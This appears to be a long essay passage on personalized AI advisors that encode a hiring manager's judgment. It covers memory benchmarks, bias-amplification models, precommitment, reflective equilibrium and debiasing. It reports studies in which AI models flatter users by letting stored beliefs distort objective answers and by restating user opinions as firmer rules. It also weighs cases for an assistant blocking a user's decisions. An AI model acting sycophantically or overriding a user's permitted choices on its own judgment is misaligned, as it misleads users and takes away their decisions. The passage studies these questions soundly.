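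Two benchmarks report much more alarming figures, but neither measures how often these failures happen in everyday use. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored memories followed by questions that called for an objective answer. The median model let the user's stored beliefs distort its answer in 97.8% of the 200 sycophancy cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If the three answers failed independently, a 72% failure rate per answer would produce the 97.8% figure. Failures fell substantially when the researchers turned the memories off, so memory was responsible for much of the problem.

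*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tests whether assistants use personal information when they shouldn't. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, but only about a quarter of the 1,700 questions concern sycophancy. The rest test for irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers. On questions that contained a factual error related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. The models also gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

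Some memories are relevant, so an agent shouldn't ignore them all. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an agent can tell when to use a memory, limit it, update it or leave it out. In the manager's case, an applicant's score should take into account a note that the job now requires night shifts, but not a note that she prefers short reports.

### Opinions that come back as rules

An agent can also reuse a belief in a stronger form than the one it saved. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write their own notes about a user and reuse them in later chats. In one example, a simulated user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and wants a method called Sentimental Archiving, in which people keep everything. The agent saves this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a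 client and doesn't mention the method. The agent tells the client to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

The researchers ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models and two agent systems. They erased the first chat before starting the second, so only the agent's own notes could carry the claim across. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The second figure is high because models sometimes agreed with the user even without a note. Part of the gap may exist because agents save claims they already accept. But a strong instruction against saving reduced failures to the level of runs that had saved nothing, which suggests that the notes themselves contributed to the failures.

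In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had. Staiman and Zhou, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, similarly warn researchers that a past opinion can turn into an assumed fact. The manager's remark that gaps in a CV worry her could become the note "Treats career gaps as a red flag". If she later reads that line in her own scoring guide, she may take it for a considered policy.

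Newer models relied on the earlier claim much less often. Across the two agent systems, GPT-5.5's answers relied on it 71% and 53% of the time, compared with 15% and 13% for GPT-6-Sol. DeepSeek's models improved by a similar amount. This is partly because the newer models saved the claims less often, but saving a claim still more than doubled their failure rate.

### Refitting on decisions the framework has influenced

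Mao and colleagues followed each claim through one later chat. A personal framework could go through many rounds in which the assistant learns from the manager's scores, advises her, and then learns from the scores she gives after hearing its advice.

A simple formula shows what could happen. Suppose her bias is $b$ points and the framework's version of it is $k$ times as large, so $k$ measures amplification. She moves a share $\alpha$ of the way from her own score to the framework's, which is her reliance on it. Her new scores then have a bias of $(1-\alpha)b + \alpha k b$. If evidence from outcomes also removes a share $c$ of the bias in each round, then

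$$b_{t+1} = b_t\,[1 + \alpha(k-1) - c].$$

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. Her career-break penalty starts at 6 points, she moves halfway toward the framework's score each round ($\alpha = 0.5$), and the framework exaggerates the penalty by a fifth ($k = 1.2$). Without correction, her bias grows by 10% per round and reaches about 9.7 points after five rounds. If the correction $c$ is above 0.1, it outweighs the amplification and the bias shrinks. She may not get that much correction, because she never sees how the people she rejects would have done.

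The formula assumes that her own judgment shifts as much as her final scores do. If she instead started from her original 6-point penalty for every applicant and then moved halfway toward the framework, her final bias would level off at 7.5 points. The result therefore depends on whether the advice changes people's own judgment. It did to some extent for Glickman and Sharot's participants, since the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's also changed.

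Refitting can also make a framework look more accurate than it is. The manager's scores typically differed from the framework's predictions by 8 points. Once she moves halfway toward its score each time, they typically differ by only 4. If the assistant tested itself on her recent decisions, its typical error would be half as large, although it had learned nothing new about her or the applicants. Since people tend to rely more on a model that agrees with them, this might lead her to trust it more. The assistant can avoid this mistake by recording the score she gives before she sees its advice and fitting the framework only to those scores.

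### What happens if the framework copies the bias exactly

A perfectly faithful framework has a $k$ of 1, so the middle term of the formula disappears. However much the manager relies on the framework, her bias stays at 6 points and shrinks only if something corrects it. The evidence on amplification therefore doesn't apply directly here. Glickman and Sharot's network had a $k$ of about 5, because it turned a 3-point lean into a 15-point one. Another of their networks, trained on nearly clean labels, is a closer match because it passed on a 3-point lean unchanged.

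A real framework will rarely be that exact. The manager's old files include so few career breaks that the estimated penalty could easily be 10 points instead of 6, which would make $k$ about 1.7. It could just as easily be 2 points, and relying on the framework would then reduce her bias. Such errors cancel out across many users but not for her. Notes that overstate her opinions are more likely to push $k$ above 1.

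Even an exact copy can do harm if nobody updates it. Suppose outcomes would remove 10% of her bias each round, so that without the framework it would fall from 6 points to about 3.5 after five rounds and eventually disappear. Now she moves halfway toward a framework that still has the original 6-point penalty. Each round, the framework pulls her back toward her old judgment, and her bias settles at

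$$\frac{\alpha \cdot 6}{\alpha + c} = \frac{0.5 \times 6}{0.5 + 0.1} = 5 \text{ points.}$$

If the assistant instead refitted an exact copy of her reasoning after every round, her bias would fall as fast as it would without the framework, because each new copy would include what she had learned. When the framework exaggerates her bias, refitting makes the bias worse.

Something similar happened with the faces. The first group's lean toward "more sad" was nearly 7 points in the first block and averaged about 2 after that, so practice seems to have reduced it. The lean returned in participants who saw other people's answers, about 55% of which were "more sad", and thought they came from an AI. By the last block, these participants answered "more sad" 54.6% of the time, about as often as the people whose answers they had seen. Participants who saw answers from the same source but knew they came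 from people showed no clear drift. None of the participants saw answers based on their own past judgments, so the experiment can't show whether the manager would treat her framework more like an AI or more like another person.

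## When a person's judgment conflicts with their own framework

A manager's hiring framework gives an applicant 64, six points short of an offer, but she wants to hire him anyway. Whether her AI assistant should defend the score or defer to her depends on why she disagrees.

### Four explanations for a rejected score

She may just be having a generous day. Noise alone would lift an applicant whom she scores 64 on average to 70 or more about 23% of the time, so the assistant could start by asking her to look at the application again tomorrow. If she still wants to hire him, four explanations remain:

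- The framework misdescribes her. Its penalty for career breaks rests on a handful of old applications, and she may never have minded breaks that much.
- Her values have changed. She used to think a gap showed a lack of commitment, and then her brother took a year off to look after his children.
- She is yielding to temptation. The post has been empty for three months, and hiring this man would end the search.
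- The case shows that the framework was wrong. She accepted the penalty because skills go out of date, but his are plainly current.

In the last situation, she still wants the same thing but has found that her rule doesn't achieve it. That also makes it different from a broken-leg case, where a rare fact overrides a formula that is still sound for everyone else.

Lang discusses misdescription, changed values and temptation, and suggests listening to how the person words the objection. "I have never thought that" points to a misdescription, and "I no longer think that" to a change of values. But people yielding to temptation make the same claims, either insincerely or because they are mistaken about themselves.

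### The case for enforcement

If temptation explains the conflict, the manager might want the assistant to stop her. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged for release.

The philosopher Jon Elster made this story the standard example of precommitment. In his definition, as Verbeek (2007) gives it, a person commits herself by acting now in a way that leaves her fewer options later. If $A$ is the set of options she would otherwise have had, and $A'$ is the set she has left, then

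$$A' \subsetneq A.$$

If the manager tells the assistant to block every offer below 70, she gives up the option to hire in those cases. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) argues that people sometimes gain by having fewer options, although they usually prefer more. He also thought that people always choose what they prefer at the moment of choice, so resolving to sail past the Sirens would not have helped Ulysses. If he was wrong, and people can sometimes stick to a plan against their current wishes, reminding the manager of her rule might occasionally work as well as blocking the offer.

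Not every predictable change of preference calls for restricting one's later choices. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling compares two hotel guests who each expect to want to watch a late movie. One is happy about it and makes sure the room has a television. The other is in conflict with his later self: he wishes he wouldn't watch, and would pay extra for a room where the television doesn't work.

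Psychiatry offers the best real case for binding. In a self-binding directive, a person instructs clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future severe episode of illness. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people with the condition, 719 of whom (77%) endorsed the idea. Of the 463 supporters whose written reasons the researchers analyzed, 89% mentioned that illness distorts their thinking. The response rate was under 6%, so support among people with bipolar disorder in general could be quite different. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

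In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students a question that applies to all these cases, which is how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is that the goddess Circe had warned Ulysses about the Sirens, so he could tell the crew in advance what would change his mind. Many people with bipolar disorder can also describe beforehand what an episode looks like. In both cases, others can recognize the dangerous state without relying on what the person decides while in it.

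The manager's disagreement with a score has no such marker. If the assistant treated her disagreement as proof that she was being tempted, it would never conclude that she was right and her framework was wrong.

### Why the earlier self has no automatic authority

*Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (Bagchi, 2018) objects that people continually revise their values and plans, so a binding promise or contract serves their older values at the expense of their newer ones. A scoring guide does the same. The manager wrote hers a year ago, and it isn't obvious why the values she held then should outrank those she holds now.

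A common argument for following the scoring guide over the manager's current judgment is that she was calmer when she wrote it. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view of precommitment, in which a person decides something while calm to prevent decisions made in the heat of emotion. According to Schelling, Elster also proposed that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. That test would always favor the scoring guide, because the guide is the manager's plan.

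Schelling came to doubt that the calmer judgment is always the one to follow. He describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab begs them not to, but afterwards seems to bear them no grudge. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, but then noticed that Ahab's later acceptance proves little, because by then he no longer faces the iron. He concluded that he had no way to weigh an hour of agony against a life and was only "taking sides". He had a similar worry about people who refuse to get out of bed, because "I write only when I am awake". The manager likewise wrote her guide with no applicant in front of her, which kept her calm but also kept her from seeing what a particular applicant might teach her.

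*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes a stricter condition. A person can authorize others to ignore her later wishes only insofar as her earlier will expresses, better than her later will does, the values she still has at the later time.

Under this condition, enforcement is legitimate in only one of the four situations. If the manager is yielding to temptation, enforcement is legitimate because she still cares about hiring well and the guide expresses that better than her impatience does. If the guide misdescribes her, it never expressed her values. If her values have changed, it expresses ones she has given up. If the case has exposed a bad rule, her judgment of the applicant expresses her values better than the rule does. The assistant can't tell from the disagreement alone which situation it is in.

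### Reflective equilibrium

If rules and judgments about cases can each reveal mistakes in the other, neither should automatically overrule the other. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people handle this in logic. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit our judgments about particular inferences. When a rule and a judgment conflict, we change whichever we are less willing to keep.

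John Rawls extended the approach to ethics and called its goal reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, his method begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would account for those judgments, and revise the principles or the judgments until the two agree.

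In one round with her assistant, the manager could first set aside an applicant she approved late on a Friday because she wanted the post filled, leaving three she has thought about properly. Her rule takes 6 points off for a career break. When the assistant asks what the rule is for, she answers that skills go out of date. She considers taking the 6 points off for outdated skills instead, whether or not there was a break.

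| Applicant | Her first judgment | Score under the old rule | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year break, current skills | Hire | 64 | 70 |
| Five-year break, outdated skills | Reject | 66 | 66 |
| No break, outdated skills | Hire | 71 | 65 |

The old rule conflicts with her judgment about the man with current skills. She is surer about him than about the rule, so she adopts the new rule, which raises his score to 70. But the new rule also lowers the score of the applicant with no break to 65, and she had wanted to hire that person too. She looks for a difference that would justify an exception and finds only that the CV had no gap, so she keeps the new rule and gives up her judgment about that applicant. After revising the rule once and a judgment once, she has a rule that agrees with her judgments on all three applicants.

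So far this is close to narrow reflective equilibrium, which fits principles to the judgments a person started with and allows only minor corrections. Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology and other fields. For the manager, the relevant findings would include evidence about how people with career breaks perform.

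A coherent set of prejudices can pass the same test. The manager could have resolved the conflict by deciding that the man with the two-year break shouldn't get the job after all. Her old rule would then have matched her judgments about all three applicants, and she would have changed one thing instead of two. An assistant that looked for the smallest revision would have recommended this, leaving her with a consistent framework that still penalized career breaks.

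The philosopher Richard Brandt raised the general objection in 1979 that a person finding a moral belief convincing is no reason to think it credible, and that making such beliefs fit together doesn't change this. Defenders reply, plausibly, that wide reflection exposes a prejudice to many more things that might contradict it. But someone who starts with terrible convictions and holds them firmly enough may still have them at the end. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's main defenders, accepts that a person can follow it conscientiously and still not be justified in holding the resulting principles.

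Rawls let people discard judgments in which they had little confidence, which can make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels only a faint pull toward equality. If he discards his faint judgments, he loses the ones most likely to correct him. The manager's doubts about her penalty may also begin as a vague discomfort with one rejection, so the assistant should record her hesitant judgments as well as her firm ones. It should also vary the order of the cases it shows her, because a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that order affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that reflection didn't reduce the effect.

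### An advisor that follows the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, hope that an AI could prompt adjustments of this kind. Their advisor works from the user's own values, so each recommendation takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." For example, someone who cares about animal welfare would learn which nearby restaurant serves only humanely raised meat. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to limit the advice with basic filters, such as one against advising people to kill or steal.

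An AI advisor that applies a user's own principles will sometimes recommend things that seem wrong to the user, and Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a strength. Suppose it tells a committed utilitarian to give half her income to charity. She might accept that she is morally required to give more than she had thought, or compromise by giving a third. She might also conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt a milder principle, such as a duty to help others when doing so requires little sacrifice.

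Any of these could be a sound step toward reflective equilibrium, but a person who simply wants to keep her money could also take the last two and describe them in the same words. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that sensors might warn people when anger or low blood sugar is likely to distort their judgment. This would help in some cases, because the advisor would have a sign of distorted judgment that doesn't depend on the user's conclusion, but people can also make excuses when they are calm and not hungry.

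### The Anchoring Problem

Lang uses the same example to introduce what he calls the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user set out with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values the user now professes. An advisor that drops anchor will treat real growth as backsliding, while one that chases the horizon will accept every excuse.

His advisor keeps one model of the user as they are and another of who they aspire to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian who wants to give up meat again might ask whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. If the advisor reminds the user that they hope to become vegetarian again, and the user replies that this is not who they want to be, the advisor has to either revise its model of who the user aspires to be or stand by it.

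Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state a similar choice mathematically. Let $R_\theta$ be the value that a person with outlook $\theta$ places on what an AI does at each step, when action $a_t$ takes the world from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The AI could maximize either of these totals:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

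The initial version judges every step by the outlook the person began with, while the real-time version uses the outlook they have at that step. In their example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further one at +100. If there are more than two steps, an AI that maximizes the real-time total will convert him. One that maximizes the initial total won't, but if Bob had been a believer at the start, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

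Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings. They also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems welcome. Bob's numbers, for example, would also fit a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the later ones. No formula of this type can therefore determine which outlook an advisor should follow.

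### Akrasia, aspiration and Huckleberry Finn

Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, to tell excuses from growth. Some conflicts arise only because a person can't do everything. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both, and thinking it over can help. The vegetarian's conflict is different because the pleasure of eating meat shouldn't count at all from the outlook she endorses, but is a perfectly good reason from her other outlook. She has no neutral standpoint from which to weigh the two. If she eats the dish, she acts on the outlook she doesn't endorse and can truthfully say that she knew better.

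An aspirant, in Callard's sense, is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully have. Someone might attend concerts because she hopes to learn to love music, although she can't yet hear what there is to love. Her reasons depend partly on a value she is still acquiring, so she may explain them badly. An advisor that demands a clear explanation could mistake her for someone making excuses.

Lang therefore has the advisor default to supporting the outlook the user endorses, but lets the user challenge it, because the other outlook may be an emerging value. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is the standard example. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong and feels guilty, yet he helps Jim and lies to slave hunters to protect him. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia, in which a person acts better by going against their stated principles. An assistant that had faithfully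 codified Huck's principles would have advised him to turn Jim in.

### Co-reasoning

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", an ongoing conversation in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. The advisor contributes patterns from the user's past, and the user contributes what they felt and what has happened in their life since. When a user disowns a value, the advisor might ask whether they ever held it, what went through their mind when they heard the advice, and whether they have met similar demands before. The user doesn't have to prove that the new value is a good one, only that it is now theirs. A change that is abrupt, significant and weakly motivated needs more justification than a small one with an obvious cause. If the evidence is inconclusive, the advisor leaves its models as they are.

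For the manager, this might work quite well. If she has been uneasy about her rule on career breaks since her brother's year at home, the assistant should accept the change readily. If she first mentions it three months into a search, with an available candidate in front of her, the assistant should ask more. It could usefully ask whether she wants to reopen the last five applications she rejected because of a break. If she has revised the rule, she should accept what follows for those applicants too, since people who are making an excuse usually want it to cover a single case.

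Huck would do badly in such a conversation. His departure from his principles is sudden and momentous, and he has no argument for it. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself is evidence of akrasia, while feeling estranged from the old value is evidence of real change. Huck feels guilty, which would count as evidence of akrasia. Lang acknowledges that these signs can mislead, but they mislead in one direction, against people who have absorbed bad principles and are only beginning to doubt them. Co-reasoning also favors people who can explain themselves well. The jam experiments suggest that the reasons people can put into words may not be the ones that move them, so a polished excuse could be more persuasive than an honest hunch.

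The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raises a separate worry in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that the advisor and its user have unequal power. An advisor with perfect recall can always answer a change of mind with "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, agrees that a user would find this hard to resist and thinks they should find it hard, since the same evidence from thirty friends or a long private journal would be hard to resist too.

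That reply is a convincing argument that the user used to hold the value, but a weaker one that they still do, because anyone who has just changed their mind will have a long record of judging the other way. The 132 occasions also may not be independent evidence. If the manager's framework advised her on most of them, they partly reflect its influence on her.

Letting users personalize the standards for accepting changes creates another problem. Lang's advisor uses a theory of how values change to decide whether a revision is genuine. If the user can revise that theory too, the advisor must use the old theory to approve the new one, and by approving it, the advisor rejects the basis for its approval. Lang concludes that some commitments can't be personalized, including basic logic, standards of evidence and the theory of value change itself. He suggests that developers disclose these choices.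 His own design, for example, might be labeled "Callardian".

The logical problem may be less serious than it looks, since clubs change their voting rules by voting under the old ones. But in practice, a person under temptation would try to change the standards first. If the manager has to wait a week before she can change her scoring guide, she can abolish the wait and then change the guide. To prevent this, someone has to make the waiting rule harder to change than the guide. On Lang's account, the developer does this, so even a fully personalized advisor rests on a few values that the user didn't choose.

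### Reminding, asking, delaying and blocking

An assistant can resist the manager's decision more or less strongly. Each grade of enforcement rests on a different assumption about which version of her is right:

| Grade | What happens when she tries to hire the applicant with 64 | Who it assumes is right | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | The assistant shows her the score and the rule behind it | The manager now, once she has the facts | She knows the rule and is tempted anyway |
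| Asking for a reason | She has to write down why before the offer goes out | The manager now, if she can explain herself | Her reason is good but she can't express it |
| Imposing a delay | The offer waits for a few days | The manager after the wait, whatever she decides | The applicant takes another job |
| Blocking | The assistant sends no offer below 70 | The manager who wrote the guide | The guide is wrong or out of date |

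Hospitals have tried several of these grades in prescribing software. The comparison is loose because the software's rules come from medical guidelines, not the doctor's own past decisions. Prescribers often override plain reminders. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018) found that prescribers at an English hospital overrode 69% of alerts, and cites earlier studies with rates between 49% and 96%.

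A high override rate need not mean that people are ignoring good advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, but their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Those are sensible reasons to wait, and the hospital knew about them only because the software prompted doctors to explain their overrides.

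Strong barriers do change behavior. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (2019) describes a system that required doctors to phone the laboratory if they wanted to repeat a test. They called after only 3% of the alerts. The inconvenience deterred most repeat orders, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the abandoned tests were unnecessary. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that nearly all reported better prescribing. But in one, a near-total block on combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

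Delay has the longest history. Schelling notes that American law won't enforce a promise people make to themselves, so a health resort can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if he had earlier begged it not to let him go. The law relies mainly on waiting periods, such as the interval between two readings of a bill. These protect people from impulses that last long enough to act on but pass before the delay ends.

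A delay also produces evidence that no single conversation can. With invented numbers, say that one in five of the manager's sudden changes of mind is real, and that a real change lasts a week 90% of the time while a passing temptation lasts a week 20% of the time. If she still holds the new view after a week, the probability that it is real has risen from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 53\%.$$

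After a second week it would be about 84%, if the same rates apply. Waiting can't show whether her new view is better than the old one, and it wouldn't have helped Huck, who had to answer the slave hunters on the spot.

Blocking is the hardest grade to justify. Lang argues, by analogy with John Stuart Mill's case against selling oneself into slavery, that a person can't coherently use personalization to submit to an assistant that disregards her own perspective. A narrower block seems defensible if she asked for it in advance, if something other than her disagreement shows that she is in a risky state, and if a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, she might tell the assistant never to send an offer after midnight. Her wish to hire the man who scored 64 comes with no such independent sign of risk.

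The assistant can also treat the hire and the rule as separate questions. The manager could make the offer today and record her reason, while the guide stays unchanged until she shows she would apply the change to everyone. This fits Lang's model, in which the advisor holds users to account "not by vetoing or coercing them" but by declining to revise its picture of them without good grounds. If she then makes the same exception for four more applicants, the record will contain a much better case for changing the guide than she had on the first day.

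## How an assistant can challenge the framework itself

A record of exceptions exposes only the flaws that the manager notices. She questioned the score of 64 because she liked the applicant. If another applicant's score is 6 points too low because they wrote the timed work sample in a second language, she won't question it, since nothing about it looks wrong to her. To find errors like that, the assistant has to question the framework when nobody has complained about it.

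### Five targets and the evidence each needs

If the assistant asks "Are you sure about this guide?", the manager has nothing to check. A more useful challenge names the part that might be wrong, because different faults need different evidence:

| What may be wrong | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A misapplied rule | The assistant counted parental leave as a career break, though the applicant never left her job | The applicant's file and the wording of the rule |
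| A missed exception | The guide discounts a bad reference after a dispute, but this dispute was about missing money | The purpose of the rule and the facts of the case |
| A wrong weight | A career break costs 6 points | How people with and without breaks performed once hired |
| A missing cue | The guide ignores whether someone wrote the work sample in a second language | Performance records, plus facts the guide doesn't use |
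| A questionable goal | The guide aims at first-year results and ignores how long people stay | The manager's reasons for wanting one or the other |

She can settle a misapplied rule or a missed exception by looking closely at one applicant. Weights and missing cues take many applicants, because any one person's success is partly luck. The assistant can compare how people performed with what the guide predicted, on the same scale:

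$$u = \text{performance} - \text{score}$$

The guide already considers career breaks, so if $u$ averages 6 points higher for people with career breaks than for everyone else, the guide gives that cue the wrong weight. The same gap for people who write in a second language means the guide lacks a cue, because it doesn't consider second-language writing at all.

Outcomes can't settle the goal in this way, because nobody can calculate $u$ without first deciding what counts as performance. Suppose the manager cares about first-year results and about how long people stay, and results make up a share $\lambda$ of what she wants. If she measures both on the same scale, the best-fitting weight for any cue is

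$$w = \lambda\, w_{\text{results}} + (1-\lambda)\, w_{\text{staying}}$$

Suppose experience at a rival firm raises someone's predicted results by 4 points but lowers their predicted retention by 2, because rivals lure such people back. The weight on that experience is then $6\lambda - 2$, so the experience should count in an applicant's favor only if $\lambda$ is above one third. The firm can estimate the 4 and the 2 from its records, but not $\lambda$. Facts may still influence her choice of $\lambda$, since she might care more about whether hires stay if she learned how much it costs to replace them.

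Records can show whether people who return from a career break do worse work, but not whether she should penalize them for the break.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested an idea they trace to Francis Bacon, that people misjudge things because they don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 people, they studied how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted some people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

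Most people may already believe they are being fair, in which case telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. The assistant should therefore avoid asking the manager to be fair to people with career breaks. It could instead ask, "Suppose people returning from a break do better here than your scores predict. What in this file would fit that?" Her answer may suggest an exception or a missing cue, but it is only a hypothesis until someone checks it.

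### A second estimate that assumes the first was wrong

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) uses the same idea to improve numerical estimates. The method is called dialectical bootstrapping, though it doesn't involve fitting a model to anyone's judgments. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, decides whether it was too high or too low, and estimates again. The final answer is the average of the two estimates.

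The second estimate doesn't have to be better than the first. If the first has an error of $e_1$ (above zero, say) and the second an error of $e_2$, the average beats the first whenever

$$\left|\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right| < e_1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad -3e_1 < e_2 < e_1.$$

A second estimate that errs in the opposite direction from the manager's can be almost three times as far off and still improve the average. For example, the manager gives the applicant with a career break 68 when the applicant deserves 74. Any second score between 68 and 92 would bring the average of the two scores closer to 74, and a second score of 72 or more would get the applicant the job.

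In the experiment, 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events and typically missed by about 131 years. Half of them then followed the steps above, and the others estimated again without them. Averaging the two estimates reduced errors by 4.1% for students who had assumed their first estimates were wrong, but by only 0.3% for those who had repeated the task. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's would have reduced errors by 7.1%. About a quarter of the students who used the method became less accurate.

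The advantage over repeating the task is disputed. Chris White and John Antonakis reanalyzed the data with another measure of accuracy and found no advantage. In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig accept that the result depends on the measure. Students who just estimated again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% for students who assumed it was wrong. Herzog and Hertwig think a measure should credit the method for getting people to change their answers, while White and Antonakis preferred one that did not.

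*Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* reports five later experiments with 6,425 adults. The average of a person's two estimates was more accurate when they made the second as someone they often disagree with would. But a reanalysis of those data found no benefit. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* offers an explanation. In its three further experiments, with 2,884 people, the technique improved accuracy on difficult questions and reduced it on easier ones. For example, if the manager correctly scores someone 72 and the assistant gets her to produce a second score of 64, her average falls to 68 and a good applicant loses the job.

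### Challenging where errors are likely

The same thing happens in conversation with an AI. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* describes two experiments in which 807 adults predicted events, explained their reasoning to a language model that either supported or criticized it, and then predicted again. When people's first predictions were wrong, they ended up more accurate after talking to the critical model than after talking to the supportive one. When their first predictions were accurate, talking to a model made them less accurate.

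Whether a challenge is worth making therefore depends on how often the person is wrong. Suppose that challenges lead the manager to correct 30% of her wrong decisions and abandon 10% of her right ones. If a share $p$ of her decisions are wrong, challenging them all helps only if

$$0.3\,p > 0.1\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.25.$$

If 15 of 100 decisions are wrong, challenging all 100 corrects 4.5 wrong decisions on average and spoils 8.5 right ones. If the assistant can pick out 20 decisions of which 8 are wrong, and challenges only those 20, it corrects 2.4 and spoils 1.2. It might find such a group among applicants who score just below 70, who have a feature that was rare in her old files, or whom a colleague's framework would score quite differently.

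### Asking for the user's judgment first

The assistant can only see where the manager's judgment differs from her framework if she scores the applicant before seeing the framework's score. If her score is 72 and the framework's is 64, the assistant can ask what she noticed that the framework didn't count.

Asking first has a drawback, because people who already have an answer tend to discount others. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, found in four studies of people working in pairs that partners gave too little weight to each other's numerical estimates, especially those far from their own. The manager may therefore dismiss a framework's score most readily when it is furthest from hers, which is when one of the two is most likely to contain a large error. Showing her which cue accounts for the gap would probably work better than repeating the score. People in the predictions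 study also gave their own answer first, but they did so in every condition, so the study can't show how much that step contributed.

### Comparing with outcomes and other people's frameworks

Comparison with outcomes gives the manager task information, which she can't get from her own weights. A colleague's framework is easier to obtain and can suggest where to look. If her weights are $w_i$, the colleague's are $v_i$, and both use the same marks $x_i$, the gap between their scores for an applicant is

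$$\sum_i (w_i - v_i)\,x_i$$

plus any difference in their starting points. The assistant can therefore tell her exactly which cues they disagree about. If her guide gives someone 64 and the colleague's gives 70, and all 6 points come from the career break, she knows what to discuss.

Comparing the two managers' judgments won't show who is right when they disagree, or reveal a cue that both overlook, such as the language of the work sample. Still, the students in Herzog and Hertwig's study would have gained nearly twice as much from another person's estimate as from their own second one. So if a colleague is available, the assistant should suggest asking them before it has the manager argue with herself.

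### Socratic questioning

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant that helps people reason about moral questions through dialogue. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) distinguishes proposals in which AI supports human moral judgment from those in which an AI oracle replaces it. A Socratic assistant supports it. A researcher explaining the idea in Nautilus contrasts it with systems that recommend the best course of action based on a user's values, which won't improve the user's ability to decide. A personal framework that only returns scores is open to the same criticism.

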